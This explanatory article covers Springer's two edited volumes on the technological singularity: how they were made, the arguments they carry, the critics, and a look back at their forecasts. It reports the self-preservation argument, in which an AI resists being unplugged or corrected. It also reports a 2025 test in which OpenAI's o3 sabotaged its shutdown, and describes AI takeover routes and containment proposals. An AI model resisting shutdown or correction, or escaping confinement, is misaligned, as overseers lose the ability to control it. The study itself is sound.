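# Springer's Frontiers Collection and academic publishing on the technological singularity

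## The book series and how its first singularity volume was made

The technological singularity is a supposed point in history when accelerating technology, usually by producing greater-than-human intelligence, transforms human life in ways that past experience could not predict. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of such a "singularity" in the 1950s, and in 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism that many later writers have in mind. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restates Good's reasoning in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. A machine more intelligent than humans would be better than humans at designing machines, so it could design a machine more intelligent than any that humans could design, and that machine could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In this feedback loop, AI systems improve AI systems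 and would soon reach superintelligence, an intellect far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. The argument assumes that humans can build the first such machine and that each gain in intelligence improves design skill enough to produce the next gain.

For decades, people argued about the technological singularity mostly on internet forums and in popular books. Springer, a large academic publisher, then published two volumes on the subject, whose editors oversaw the selection and review of chapters by different authors. Amnon Eden, James Moor and colleagues edited the first, *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). The second, *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*, followed in 2017. Both belong to Springer's book series The Frontiers Collection.

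### The Frontiers Collection

Springer describes *The Frontiers Collection* as a series on "challenging and open problems at the forefront of modern science" and the philosophical debates around them. Its intended readers include scientifically literate non-specialists, and it is also meant to get scientists thinking about controversial questions outside their own field. Its stated topics include quantum physics, relativity, entropy, consciousness and complex systems.

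The series had seven editors in 2012. Four listed addresses in physics departments (North Carolina, Portland, Trinity College and Alberta), and a fifth, H. Dieter Zeh of Heidelberg, was also a physicist. Avshalom Elitzur worked in a unit for interdisciplinary studies at Bar-Ilan University, and Rudy Vaas in a centre for philosophy and the foundations of science at Giessen. None of the seven came from a computer science department, so the singularity book depended on its own four editors for expertise in AI. One of them, Eden, was a computer scientist, and the other three were philosophers.

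Springer's name on a book shows little more than that one set of editors accepted it. Each Springer series and journal has its own editors, who make their own choices, so the company can publish both a book on the singularity and an attack on the idea.

### From a conference track to a book

In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) recalls how the project began. Critics were dismissing the singularity as speculation or pseudo-science, but by 2009 Eden still could not tell exactly which claims they were attacking. Accounts of the singularity disagreed about its causes, its date and even whether the superior minds would be machines or enhanced humans. Eden, then at the University of Essex, organised a track of talks on the singularity at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Barcelona in July 2009, and another in Munich in October 2010. Speakers came from Dartmouth College,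 the Singularity Institute (a Berkeley nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013) and elsewhere. Eden's *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies* invited papers for Munich on the evidence for acceleration, the record of past technological predictions, and "safe and unsafe artificial general intelligence". Some talks considered how plausible an AI arms race was by comparing it with the Cold War.

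Eden reports that no participant argued that the risks of AI should be ignored. This is weak evidence of agreement among experts, since people who think a subject has no substance seldom attend a conference track about it. Eden concluded that a proper debate had yet to take place, and a book with opposing authors was the remedy.

The call for essays went out in the autumn of 2010, and the Lifeboat Foundation's blog carried it on 9 November as *The Singularity Hypothesis* (2010). In it, Eden, Søraker, Moor and Eric Steinhart announced an "edited, peer-reviewed volume" for The Frontiers Collection. Abstracts of 500 to 1,000 words were due by 15 January 2011 and essays of about 7,000 words by 30 September, with a decision by "30 February 2012 (tentative)". The editors wanted language free of speculation, but they opened by asking whether an intelligence explosion poses a genuine existential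 risk, or whether Alan Turing, Stephen Hawking and Alvin Toffler had deluded themselves. This was hardly neutral, since readers who doubted that any explosion would happen had to begin by disagreeing with Turing.

Anyone could answer the call, but Eden says the editors also invited virtually every scientist and philosopher who had studied the subject. In *About the Volume* the editors describe the essays as both invited and peer-reviewed. This is common for edited volumes, and the review is usually less strict than a journal's review of unsolicited papers. Neither the call nor the printed introduction gives the number of referees or rejected essays. The call set a 15-page limit, but the chapter by the philosopher David Pearce, who also co-wrote the introduction, is 38 pages long.

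One chapter, *The Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, began as an extended abstract submitted in January 2011 by Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By the time there was a full draft, Bostrom was no longer listed as an author, and Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute had become first author. Muehlhauser put the draft online while it was under peer review and asked for comments. One reader found a paragraph about acting under uncertainty hard to follow and wrote a replacement, which appears almost word for word in the printed chapter. Volunteers therefore did part of the editing in public on an internet forum, although the book was supposed to improve on that kind of forum. The abstract's central sentence, which describes a chain of events leading "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond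 humanity, remained nearly unchanged from first submission to print.

The volume includes 21 commentaries, short signed replies that the editors solicited from known critics and printed directly after the chapters. Of the 19 essays that follow the introduction, 17 received at least one commentary, although Eden wrote in 2016 that every essay had one. The chapters by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox and by David Roden received none. Most commentaries are brief (the economist Robin Hanson's reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon's 26-page chapter is two pages long), and several are by people who wrote other chapters, so believers and sceptics review one another. Ray Kurzweil replies to Theodore Modis's chapter, which criticises Kurzweil's forecasts of a singularity around 2045.

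The editors fixed the contents in June 2012 and posted their introduction online in July. The copyright page is dated 2012, but Springer's page for *Singularity Hypotheses* gives 3 April 2013 for the e-book and 13 April for the hardcover, so scholars cite the book under either year. The delay also made the text inconsistent about Muehlhauser and Salamon's affiliation, which is the Singularity Institute in the introduction and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the first page of their chapter.

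### A falsifiable conjecture, and a definition

Eden and colleagues wrote in the introduction that scientists could not take any version of the singularity seriously until someone restated it as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture", meaning one that some possible observation could count against. The editors put fifteen questions to the contributors. The first five had already appeared in Eden (2010), the organiser's own contribution at Munich, and they include the most basic questions of what exactly the hypothesis claims and whether anyone could refute or corroborate it.

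Some of the fifteen questions can be addressed with existing evidence. The editors ask what, if anything, is accelerating and by which measure, whether Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) has the standing of a law of thermodynamics, and whether a past rise in machine intelligence can be extrapolated reliably. Other questions need conceptual work, such as the necessary and sufficient conditions for an intelligence explosion, or how closely a computer would have to copy a human brain to reproduce its functions. Near the end, the editors ask about the consequences for ethics, war, art and religion, which in 2012 people could do little more than imagine.

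Their definition combines acceleration and discontinuity. Acceleration is a growing rate of increase in some quantity, which differs from author to author: computations per second per dollar for Kurzweil, economic growth for Hanson, and the flow of energy through a system of a given mass for the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson. Discontinuity is a break in human history, which may take a few hours in some accounts and years in others. The editors compare this break to a black hole, because people before the singularity supposedly cannot foresee what lies after it, just as an outside observer cannot see past the hole's event horizon.

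They then call acceleration and discontinuity jointly necessary and sufficient, but only for treating a *manuscript* as being about a technological singularity. This works as a rule for deciding which essays belong in a book, though it is far from a falsifiable conjecture. It doesn't specify which quantity accelerates, how fast it grows, or how large the break must be, and the introduction gives no observation that would count against the whole family of hypotheses. The rule is also broad enough to include Toffler's account of the shift from factories to a knowledge economy, which involves no superhuman mind.

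In 2016 Eden added superintelligence to the definition as a third condition, explaining in a footnote that the 2012 version had taken it as implied. Read strictly, the new definition excludes Toffler's shift, although Eden still cites it as an example of discontinuity. The older definition remains in use, and the philosopher David Thorstad adopts it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

### Reception

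Much of the published praise for the book reached readers through the people who made or sold it. When the paper edition came out in April 2013, the editors invited requests for "reviews or marketing information" on their *Singularity Hypotheses* blog and collected the responses there. Springer printed a selection of these endorsements on its sales page under the heading "Reviews". The AI theorist Marcus Hutter, who had written on whether intelligence can explode, said in March 2013 that the singularity had "finally" become an acceptable topic of investigation. Ted Goertzel, a sociologist and the father of the contributor Ben Goertzel, gave the book five stars on Amazon and thought many of its sceptics were attacking straw men.

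David Wood, chair of the group London Futurists, saw the book as a sign that a rigorous new field was about to be born. Springer's page quotes that sentence and Wood's congratulations to the editors, but replaces the text between them with an ellipsis. In the omitted text, which is on the blog, Wood says that the field "is not yet born", that its members disagree over fundamentals, and that the contributors often talk past each other without grasping one another's main points. This is the most useful criticism in the whole collection, because the commentaries were meant to prevent exactly that. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, recommended the book in 2016, but was less interested in the arguments for and against the singularity than in the fact that so many serious people cared about them.

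Reviews for academic journals were fewer. Akop Nazaretyan's four-page review, *Singularity Hypotheses* (2014), appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a Springer journal with its own editors. Harold Linstone, editor-in-chief of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, drafted a review for that journal, and the book's editors published excerpts in May 2013 as *Review by Hal Linstone*. In the excerpts, Linstone (2013) calls the book well organised, finds the sceptical Part IV the most provocative, and singles out Kurzweil's reply to Modis as proof that the format works. His one complaint there is that the volume neglects some of the most incisive writing on the subject, including a paper by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas on how many singularities are near. Because the book's editors chose the excerpts, they are a poor guide to how critical the whole review was. The Bayesian Investor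 blog, which had no part in the project, was less favourable. Its review, *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), found "papers of widely varying quality" along with some fairly good discussion of the ethics one might build into an AI.

### Was it the first?

By January 2016, warnings from Hawking and Elon Musk had put AI risk in the headlines, and an American think tank had called them both luddites. Eden responded with *The Singularity Controversy*, a self-funded report for policy makers, subtitled in part "Conclusions from the Battle on the Legitimacy of the Debate". It mainly argues that critics keep refuting film plots instead of the serious case for concern. In the *Terminator* series a malevolent machine hunts people down, but the writers Eden takes seriously worry about a machine's indifference. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without intending to exterminate it, and a superintelligence might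 treat humans the same way. Eden adds that journalists confuse two opposite prospects covered by the word "singularity", dangerous machines and vastly enhanced humans. Eden also considers the dangers of AI similar in kind to those of other powerful technologies. In 1975 biologists at the Asilomar conference paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA and agreed on safety rules, and the research continued.

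This is a fair reply to anyone who equates the argument with *The Terminator*, but it gives no reason to believe that superintelligence is likely. One of the questions Eden leaves open is also a problem for the 2012 project, because Eden concedes that researchers lack a working measure of whether AI systems are becoming more intelligent. Without one, nobody can test the claim that machine intelligence is accelerating, which is the version of the hypothesis that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

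The same report describes *Singularity Hypotheses* as "the first peer-reviewed collection on superintelligence". An obvious rival is the symposium on Chalmers's 2010 paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the paper and ran the first of two special issues on it in early 2012. Awret (2012), introducing them, promised more than 20 solicited commentaries, and Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, thanked contributors for 26 pieces. The symposium was about superintelligence, since Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to that level. Imprint Academic, the journal's publisher, lists Ben Goertzel, Hanson and Francis Heylighen in the first issue, and all three also wrote for the Springer volume. Eden knew of the symposium, because the Springer volume's 2012 introduction cites it as notable recent work.

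Eden's claim could still stand if the journal had not really reviewed the commentaries. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (2014) describes itself as peer-reviewed, but journals often review invited replies less strictly. A commenter made that point under the March 2012 forum post *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* (lukeprog, 2012), but admitted not knowing what had happened in this case. A footnote in Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter gives slight evidence of loose editing. It reports that the journal printed a faulty draft of the computer scientist Drew McDermott's commentary because of a misunderstanding with the editors. But Springer's volume also consisted largely of solicited work, so a standard strict enough to exclude the symposium would also cast doubt on the book.

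Eden's volume can reasonably be called the first peer-reviewed *book* on superintelligence, because the journal's two special issues weren't collected into a book until *The Singularity* (Awret, 2016). But the first of those issues came out more than a year before Eden's volume went on sale.

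## The arguments in Singularity Hypotheses (2012)

In Part I of the book, which Eden and colleagues edited, contributors argue that superintelligent machines are likely. Contributors to Part II ask what such machines would want. Part III is about people who enhance or copy their own minds, and Part IV contains the sceptics' chapters. Staff of MIRI, a small nonprofit, wrote three of the nine chapters in Parts I and II.

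### Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon open Part I with the fullest version of the argument. They start by claiming there is a substantial chance that, before 2100, people will build human-level AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in virtually all domains of interest. Cheaper hardware, bigger datasets and rivalry between countries could bring it sooner, while the end of Moore's law or societal collapse could delay it. They think nobody should be 90% confident either way, and they call their own claim about timing "not scientific". The editors had asked for falsifiable conjectures, but almost no outcome could falsify this one, since there could have been a substantial chance of human-level AI even if a century passes without it.

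Muehlhauser and Salamon use a toy model to ask what we can infer from the failure of AI so far. The field dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, 56 years before the book. Suppose someone tosses a weighted coin every year, and human-level AI arrives the first time it lands heads. If the chance of heads is 10%, the probability of 56 tails in a row is 0.9⁵⁶, or about 0.3%. If the chance is 1%, the probability is 0.99⁵⁶, or about 57%. Someone who began by thinking the two coins equally likely should now favour the second by about 200 to 1.

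The wait does much less to distinguish between slower coins. It favours a coin with a one-in-a-million chance over the 1% coin by less than two to one. Yet the 1% coin gives a 59% chance of human-level AI between 2012 and 2100, and the one-in-a-million coin gives less than 0.01%. The model rules out great optimism about the next year or two, but the claim about 2100 depends on what one believed beforehand.

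Muehlhauser and Salamon expect AI that reaches the human level to surpass it, because software has advantages that brains lack. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, whereas a program can move to faster hardware. A human researcher takes more than two decades to raise and train, but anyone with a spare computer can copy a program. Programmers can also edit an AI and test the result, and the AI could eventually do the same to itself.

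Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that a machine would have a reason to improve itself because of convergent instrumental goals, which are aims that help with almost any final goal. A machine for proving theorems and a machine for selling shoes would each do better if it kept running, controlled more resources and became more intelligent, so neither needs a built-in goal of self-improvement. When such a machine becomes better than its programmers at designing AI, the intelligence explosion that Good described begins. Humans would then have nothing to offer in a negotiation that the machines couldn't produce more cheaply themselves. Unless someone had given the machines the right goals beforehand, they might destroy what people value as a side effect of pursuing something else.

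The explosion could also come with little warning, because the last human tasks in AI design act as a bottleneck. If all tasks originally take equal time and automated ones take almost none, automating a fraction *f* of them makes the work go 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Raising *f* from 50% to 51% increases the speed-up from 2 to 2.04, while raising it from 98% to 99% increases it from 50 to 100. Years of steady automation might therefore change little until near the end. But a sceptic can use the same formula to argue that if 5% of the work consists of experiments that greater intelligence cannot speed up, research never goes more than 20 times as fast.

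*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011), an online version of the chapter Loosemore wrote with Ben Goertzel, takes up this difficulty. Loosemore and Goertzel concede that some experiments are slow and that running many in parallel doesn't always help, but suggest that a cleverer experimenter might find a quicker way to get the same knowledge. That may be right, though they admit that nobody can tell in advance how often it would work. Their conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because they define an explosion as a rise from human-level intelligence to 100 or 1,000 times that level, and would count even a climb lasting a century as one "of sorts". Over a century people could notice and correct mistakes, and Muehlhauser and Salamon are worried because they don't expect people to have that time.

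### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson answered Muehlhauser and Salamon in a short commentary, which a later forum post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, reprints in full. Hanson thinks AI is mostly irrelevant. Human capacities have grown at an accelerating rate, and values have changed faster whenever capacities did. So even without living longer, people see more change in one lifetime and overlap with younger generations who are more powerful and have different values. Hanson quotes a passage from the chapter, replacing "AI" and "machines" with "descendants", and it still makes sense.

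Muehlhauser and Salamon want to pass on values to AI with far more than the modest success parents have had with their children, and they want the world to slow down until they can. Hanson calls this "value totalitarianism". Their plan would require that AI with a transparent design be among the early and efficient kinds, and that either every team adopt good values or the first successful team stop all the others. Hanson doubts that this is feasible and distrusts the concentration of power it would need, but he still counts it among the options.

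The forum post includes a short defence of Muehlhauser and Salamon, which is that a computer virus could also be called a descendant, but nobody would conclude that we should treat it like a child. Hanson needs a reason to think that AI resembles children in the ways that matter. A commenter adds that generations of humans have disagreed about gods and about whom to fight, but that these differences are small compared with wanting to turn the Earth into computer hardware. These replies are effective against the analogy. Modest success at teaching children values has been enough because children inherit their parents' biology and grow up among people. But the replies don't answer Hanson's political objection. A plan in which one team halts all its rivals is dangerous even if the team's fears are justified, and "good values" would in practice mean the values of whoever succeeded first.

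### What the machines would want

In Part II, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm explain why they think good goals are hard to write down. They imagine a genie with immense power and no common sense, which carries out a moral rule literally. If the rule is to maximise pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with tiny minds in constant bliss. If the rule is to minimise suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone. If the rule is to satisfy people's desires, it might change the desires into ones that are easier to satisfy.

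More careful wording would help only if people knew what they valued, but Muehlhauser and Helm cite psychological research suggesting that they often don't. In one experiment, researchers asked men which of two photographed faces they found more attractive and then, by sleight of hand, gave them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen it. Muehlhauser and Helm propose that the machine aim at what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. But somebody still has to specify what better reasoning is, so part of the original problem remains.

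The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had done more than anyone to develop the idea of convergent instrumental goals. His chapter, "Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good", illustrates it with a chess robot. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that chooses whatever leads to the most wins has a reason to prevent people from unplugging it, although nobody gave it a survival instinct. This weakens the common reassurance that people can always pull the plug. By the same reasoning, the robot would also have reasons to acquire more computing power, make copies of itself, and protect its present goal from alteration.

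The argument applies only to a machine that can foresee being unplugged and plan around it, and the chess programs of 2012 could do neither. Omohundro proposes first building limited systems with constraints that engineers can prove will hold, then using them to help design safer and more powerful successors.

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals stay beneficial to humans as it improves itself. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks the greatest danger is that people conclude too early that they understand AI. They picture a mind like their own and assume that intelligence brings kindness or ambition. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox likewise describe human-like minds as a tiny part of the space of possible minds, an idea close to Bostrom's later orthogonality thesis.

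Yudkowsky's longer 2008 essay on AI as a global risk opens with the same warning and distinguishes two ways of failing. Builders may choose a goal that turns out to be terrible when a machine achieves it, or they may choose a good goal but build a machine that pursues a different one. Yudkowsky illustrates the second with a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network had learned to recognise the weather instead, and it did well in tests because the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones.

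The philosopher Colin Allen replied to Yudkowsky, and he and the ethicist Wendell Wallach replied to Omohundro. Their commentary uses the earlier title of Omohundro's chapter, "Rationally-Shaped Artificial Intelligence", as does the online table of contents by Eden and colleagues. Allen and Wallach's 2008 book *Moral Machines* is instead about systems of limited independence. They want engineers to combine explicit ethical principles with learning from experience as those systems gain autonomy. The main disagreement between this approach and Friendly AI is over whether people will be able to correct mistakes after seeing them. Gradual improvement works if they can, but Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently intelligent machine with the wrong goal to resist correction, for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged.

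The economist James Miller adds that investors may have little reason to favor Friendly AI. A firm that builds superintelligence could make its shareholders enormously rich, but it could also kill everyone or create such abundance that money loses its value. Shares would be worthless in either of the last two cases, so an investor who thinks only of returns will ignore them, and may even prefer a design incompatible with Friendly AI if it pays better when neither happens.

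### Biological and posthuman routes

David Pearce thinks the intelligence explosion will be biological. He calls humans "recursively self-improving organic robots" (quoted by Eden and colleagues) and expects them to rewrite their own genes, become superintelligent and abolish suffering throughout the living world. The feedback loop is similar to the one in Good's argument, because cleverer people would be better at genetic engineering. But it would be slow. If the changes are made in embryos, each round takes about twenty years to produce an adult scientist, while a programmer can change software and run it again the same day.

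David Roden asks what would make a being posthuman. Roden's disconnection thesis starts from the idea that humans form a system with their tools, institutions and domestic animals. A descendant of that system, biological or artificial, becomes posthuman when technological change lets it live and act outside the system, much as a feral dog lives outside human society. This definition does not depend on intelligence or on any particular body. Roden concludes that nobody can judge in advance whether posthuman lives would be good. To find out, people may have to create posthumans or become them, though they could not repeat the experiment if Yudkowsky's account of the risk is right.

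Two other chapters in Part III are about copying human brains into computers. Randal Koene hopes that minds copied this way would keep some human values. Dennis Bray, a biologist, replies in effect that a working copy may need much more than a model of neurons and their connections, because a lot happens in the chemistry inside each cell.

### The sceptics and the replies to them

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth is never exponential for long. It follows an S-curve, given by the formula

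X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Early on, the S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. When growth has covered a fraction *p* of the way to the ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by *p*/(1 − *p*). The gap reaches 15% at *p* = 13%, and Modis thinks that most people would notice it there. A trend that has just begun to bend thus has a ceiling between seven and eight times its present level. From the histories of American oil production, microchips and world population, Modis puts the remaining growth at a factor of 14 at most, too little to be alarming.

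The calculation is correct, but it shows how far away the ceiling is only once the curve has begun to bend. Before then, *p* could be 10% or a millionth. To rule out smaller values, Modis adds the premise that a process below 10% of its final size "cannot possibly" affect society seriously. Microchips are a counterexample. Intel's 1993 Pentium had 3.1 million transistors, and the 2012 Poulson chip that Modis mentions had 3.1 billion. The number of transistors per chip in 1993 was therefore at most 0.1% of its ceiling, yet personal computers were already changing how offices worked.

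Modis also believes that society restrains dangerous trends without anyone planning it. From the mid-1920s, American road deaths stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year despite huge changes in cars and laws, and Modis suggests that car safety campaigners unknowingly helped maintain this balance. The rate has since fallen by more than half. Modis attributes the fall after 1980 to people flying instead of driving, but Americans drove about twice as many miles in 2010 as in 1980.

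In his reply to Modis's chapter, Ray Kurzweil says that Modis has attacked a straw man. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but says that when one reaches its limits another takes over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys keeps growing exponentially. He considers road deaths and AIDS cases irrelevant because they aren't information technologies. As evidence that progress doesn't come from hardware alone, he cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Of that roughly 43-million-fold speedup, faster processors account for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

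Modis had anticipated the point about successive technologies and answered that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil accepts that physics sets a limit, but puts it trillions of times above present computing. They therefore disagree about how high the limit is, which Modis's general law of growth cannot settle. In a two-paragraph reply, Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the term "singularity", asks how much computing and software superhuman intelligence needs and whether progress will get that far. This is the better question, because levelling off after that point would make no difference.

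Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti are unusual sceptics because they find none of the philosophical objections to human-like AI compelling. Their doubts come from the recent history of AI and neuroscience, where they see progress slowing as researchers approach the human level. Yudkowsky replies that the reverse happened in evolution. Natural selection took far longer to get from the first brains to *Australopithecus* than from there to modern humans, so the same effort produced more intelligence over time. He adds that an AI that improves itself uses its gains to make further gains. He compares this to a nuclear pile in which each neutron releases an average of 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grows until something absorbs the neutrons.

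The nuclear example also shows how much Yudkowsky has to assume. If each neutron produces an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, their number doubles about every 1,155 generations. At 0.9994, a single neutron leads to fewer than 1,700 in all, and the reaction dies out. Growth continues only if the figure is above 1, and we can't learn the figure for machines that design machines from the fossil record. Yudkowsky is right that a forecast of slowdown should take the feedback into account, but a theory of explosion needs to show that the feedback is strong enough.

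Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argue that people who expect a singularity are fideists, meaning that their belief rests on faith. They do not deny that a singularity may come, but using a test that philosophers have applied to miracles, they find neither a proof of it from premises that are certain nor a good argument for it from observation. They consider Chalmers's first premise, that human-level AI will exist, uncertain because human minds might compute things that no ordinary computer can. Vinge answers that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for the future should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. Vinge seems right, since no forecast about technology is certain.

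A better complaint, from Bringsjord and co-authors, is that believers never explain how a superhuman machine would differ from a human-level one. Vinge's minimal answer is a greatly sped-up version of a program that passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. He calls this "weak superhumanity" and expects real superintelligence to be much more.

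Also in Part IV, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compares computer immortality with religious ideas of the afterlife. Francis Heylighen accepts the comparison but finds much of the surrounding logical analysis nitpicking. Eric Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating but thinks a singularity would be a minor event on a cosmic scale.

### The forecasts in December 2026

Modis made the most forecasts that can now be checked, and deserves credit for it, but most of them have failed. Modis thought that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72% of the population and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. By 2024 it was above 90% in both. Modis expected use elsewhere to level off for the time being at 33%, but the International Telecommunication Union estimated worldwide use at 68% in 2024.

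Modis expected transistor counts to grow less than eightfold before Moore's law ended in the late 2020s. Apple's M3 Max, released in 2023, has 92 billion transistors, about 30 times as many as Intel's Poulson processor, though it also includes a graphics processor. He also expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013. Growth averaged about 2.5% a year from 2013 to 2024, up from 1.8% in the previous twelve years, which included the financial crisis.

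Modis collected lists of turning points in the history of the universe, such as the first stars and the invention of writing, and fitted two curves to the intervals between them. The exponential curve put the next turning point in 2009 and infinite change in about 2022, which did not happen. The S-curve puts the next one in 2033, so that forecast remains open. If modern AI counts as that turning point, it came early, but there is no agreed standard for what counts. Modis wonders whether turning points seem to get closer together only because people remember recent events better. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose chapter in Part I traces a similar acceleration, raises the same doubt.

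The slowdown that Plebe and Perconti predicted has not happened either. In the autumn of 2012, a few months after the editors fixed the book's contents, a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the deep-learning boom. Bringsjord and co-authors had proposed a different milestone, a machine that writes a program from a mathematical description of a simple function. AI systems passed it years ago. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and progress has continued since.

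The AI researchers in Part I did better on methods. Schmidhuber emphasised neural networks, and Itamar Arel expected deep learning combined with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to lead towards general AI. The leading models of 2026 use both methods. At a time when research on general AI had little funding, Loosemore and Goertzel foresaw an investment boom like that of the internet in the late 1990s. By 2025 the boom had come, and the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres for AI.

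Kurzweil expected the main advances to come from reverse-engineering the brain, but that work has contributed little to today's models. Muehlhauser and Salamon hoped for a transparent design with a clearly defined goal, and Hanson named transparency as a condition of their plan. The leading systems, however, are opaque networks with no place for a programmer to write in a goal.

The idea of convergent instrumental goals now has some experimental support. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 with one. Omohundro predicted that the chess robot would behave this way, although o3 may simply have learned in training to get around obstacles.

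Muehlhauser and Salamon's forecast of human-level AI before 2100 looks much more plausible than it did in 2012, but they define such AI as matching or exceeding human intelligence in virtually all domains of interest. The leading systems outperform most people at mathematics and programming but are still far worse than people at physical work, such as housework in an unfamiliar home.

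## The 2017 volume on managing the singularity

*Call for Contributions, The Technological Singularity* (Eden, Callaghan and Miller, 2013) invited essays for a second book a month after the first went on sale. Victor Callaghan was a computer scientist at Essex, and James Miller had written a chapter for the first book. The working title was "A Pragmatic Perspective", and the editors hoped contributors would apply economics, history, psychology and political theory to the first volume's hypotheses. Authors had four weeks to send an abstract. At least one editor and one specialist would review each submission, and the book was planned for late 2014.

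The book came out in May 2017 as *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*. By then its editors were Callaghan, Miller, Yampolskiy and Stuart Armstrong, who was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eden had left, so none of the four 2012 editors remained.

The first editors had asked whether a singularity would happen. In the 2013 call, Eden and colleagues already wrote of the "upcoming technological singularity", and the longest chapters of the second book are about how to prepare for it. It can be sensible to prepare even for something unlikely. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) compares AI with asteroids. Scientists think the danger from asteroids is worth studying, although even on a high estimate the chance that one will threaten civilisation in the next hundred years is below 0.1%. Human-level AI within a century seems much more likely.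 The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets the chance of a disaster beside the chance that a technology arrives, but it does answer the objection that the subject isn't worth any research.

### Routes to catastrophe

The 2015 article also makes up most of Part I of the book. In *Academic Papers*, a list on his website, Kaj Sotala describes chapters 2 and 3 as reprints of the article "with some minor edits".

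Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a gradual route and a sudden one. In the gradual route, which requires no battle, companies and armies automate one job after another because machines are cheaper or faster. People come to rely on the machines for decisions and eventually can't replace them, even if the machines no longer serve human purposes.

The sudden route, or "hard takeoff", is one in which an AI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less. It could start in three ways:

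- Hardware may already be plentiful when someone works out the software. Estimates of the brain's computing power run from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the fastest supercomputer of 2012 managed about 10¹⁶. If the low estimate is right, that machine could have run about a hundred human-level minds. If the high one is right, it could not have run one at full speed.
- AI systems may design faster chips, run on them, and design the next chips sooner. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits into four years, until physics or the factories get in the way.
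- AI systems may improve their own software, which is Good's intelligence explosion.

A slow takeoff leaves time to correct mistakes, but Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that it also leaves time for many competing AI systems to appear, and the ones least constrained by human values might win. So they want responses that work in both slow and fast takeoffs and make nearly all advanced AI systems safe, since one laboratory's precautions can't protect the world from an unsafe system built elsewhere.

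### The responses and their verdicts

They sort the proposals into action by society, constraints imposed on an AI from outside, and the internal design of its goals.

| Type | Proposal | Verdict of Sotala and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Society | Do nothing | Unreasonable without great confidence that AI is remote or harmless, that early work is useless, or that extinction doesn't matter |
| Society | Give AI a place in law and the economy | Works only with a slow takeoff and AI systems that already have good values |
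| Society | Regulate research | Worth supporting, though hard to enforce |
| Society | Enhance humans, for example by copying minds into computers | May buy time |
| Society | Ban AI or powerful hardware | Not viable |
| External | Confine the AI and limit its contact with people | A good first defence, useless against superintelligence |
| External | Have AI systems police one another | Depends on most of them being safe |
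| Internal | Build an "oracle" that only answers questions | A stepping stone, since owners will want it to act |
| Internal | Program in moral rules, such as Asimov's laws | Too simple for what people value |
| Internal | Have the AI learn human values | The best long-term hope, if it is feasible |
| Internal | Evolve good behaviour or reward it | Unworkable |
| Internal | Copy the design of the human mind | Some promise, but less reliable than learning values |
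| Internal | Build an AI "nanny" to guard the world for a time | Promising, but perhaps as hard as the original problem |
| Internal | Require proof that changes preserve the AI's goals | Perhaps impossible, but worth attempting |
| Internal | Give the AI goals that make it easier to control | A useful supplement |

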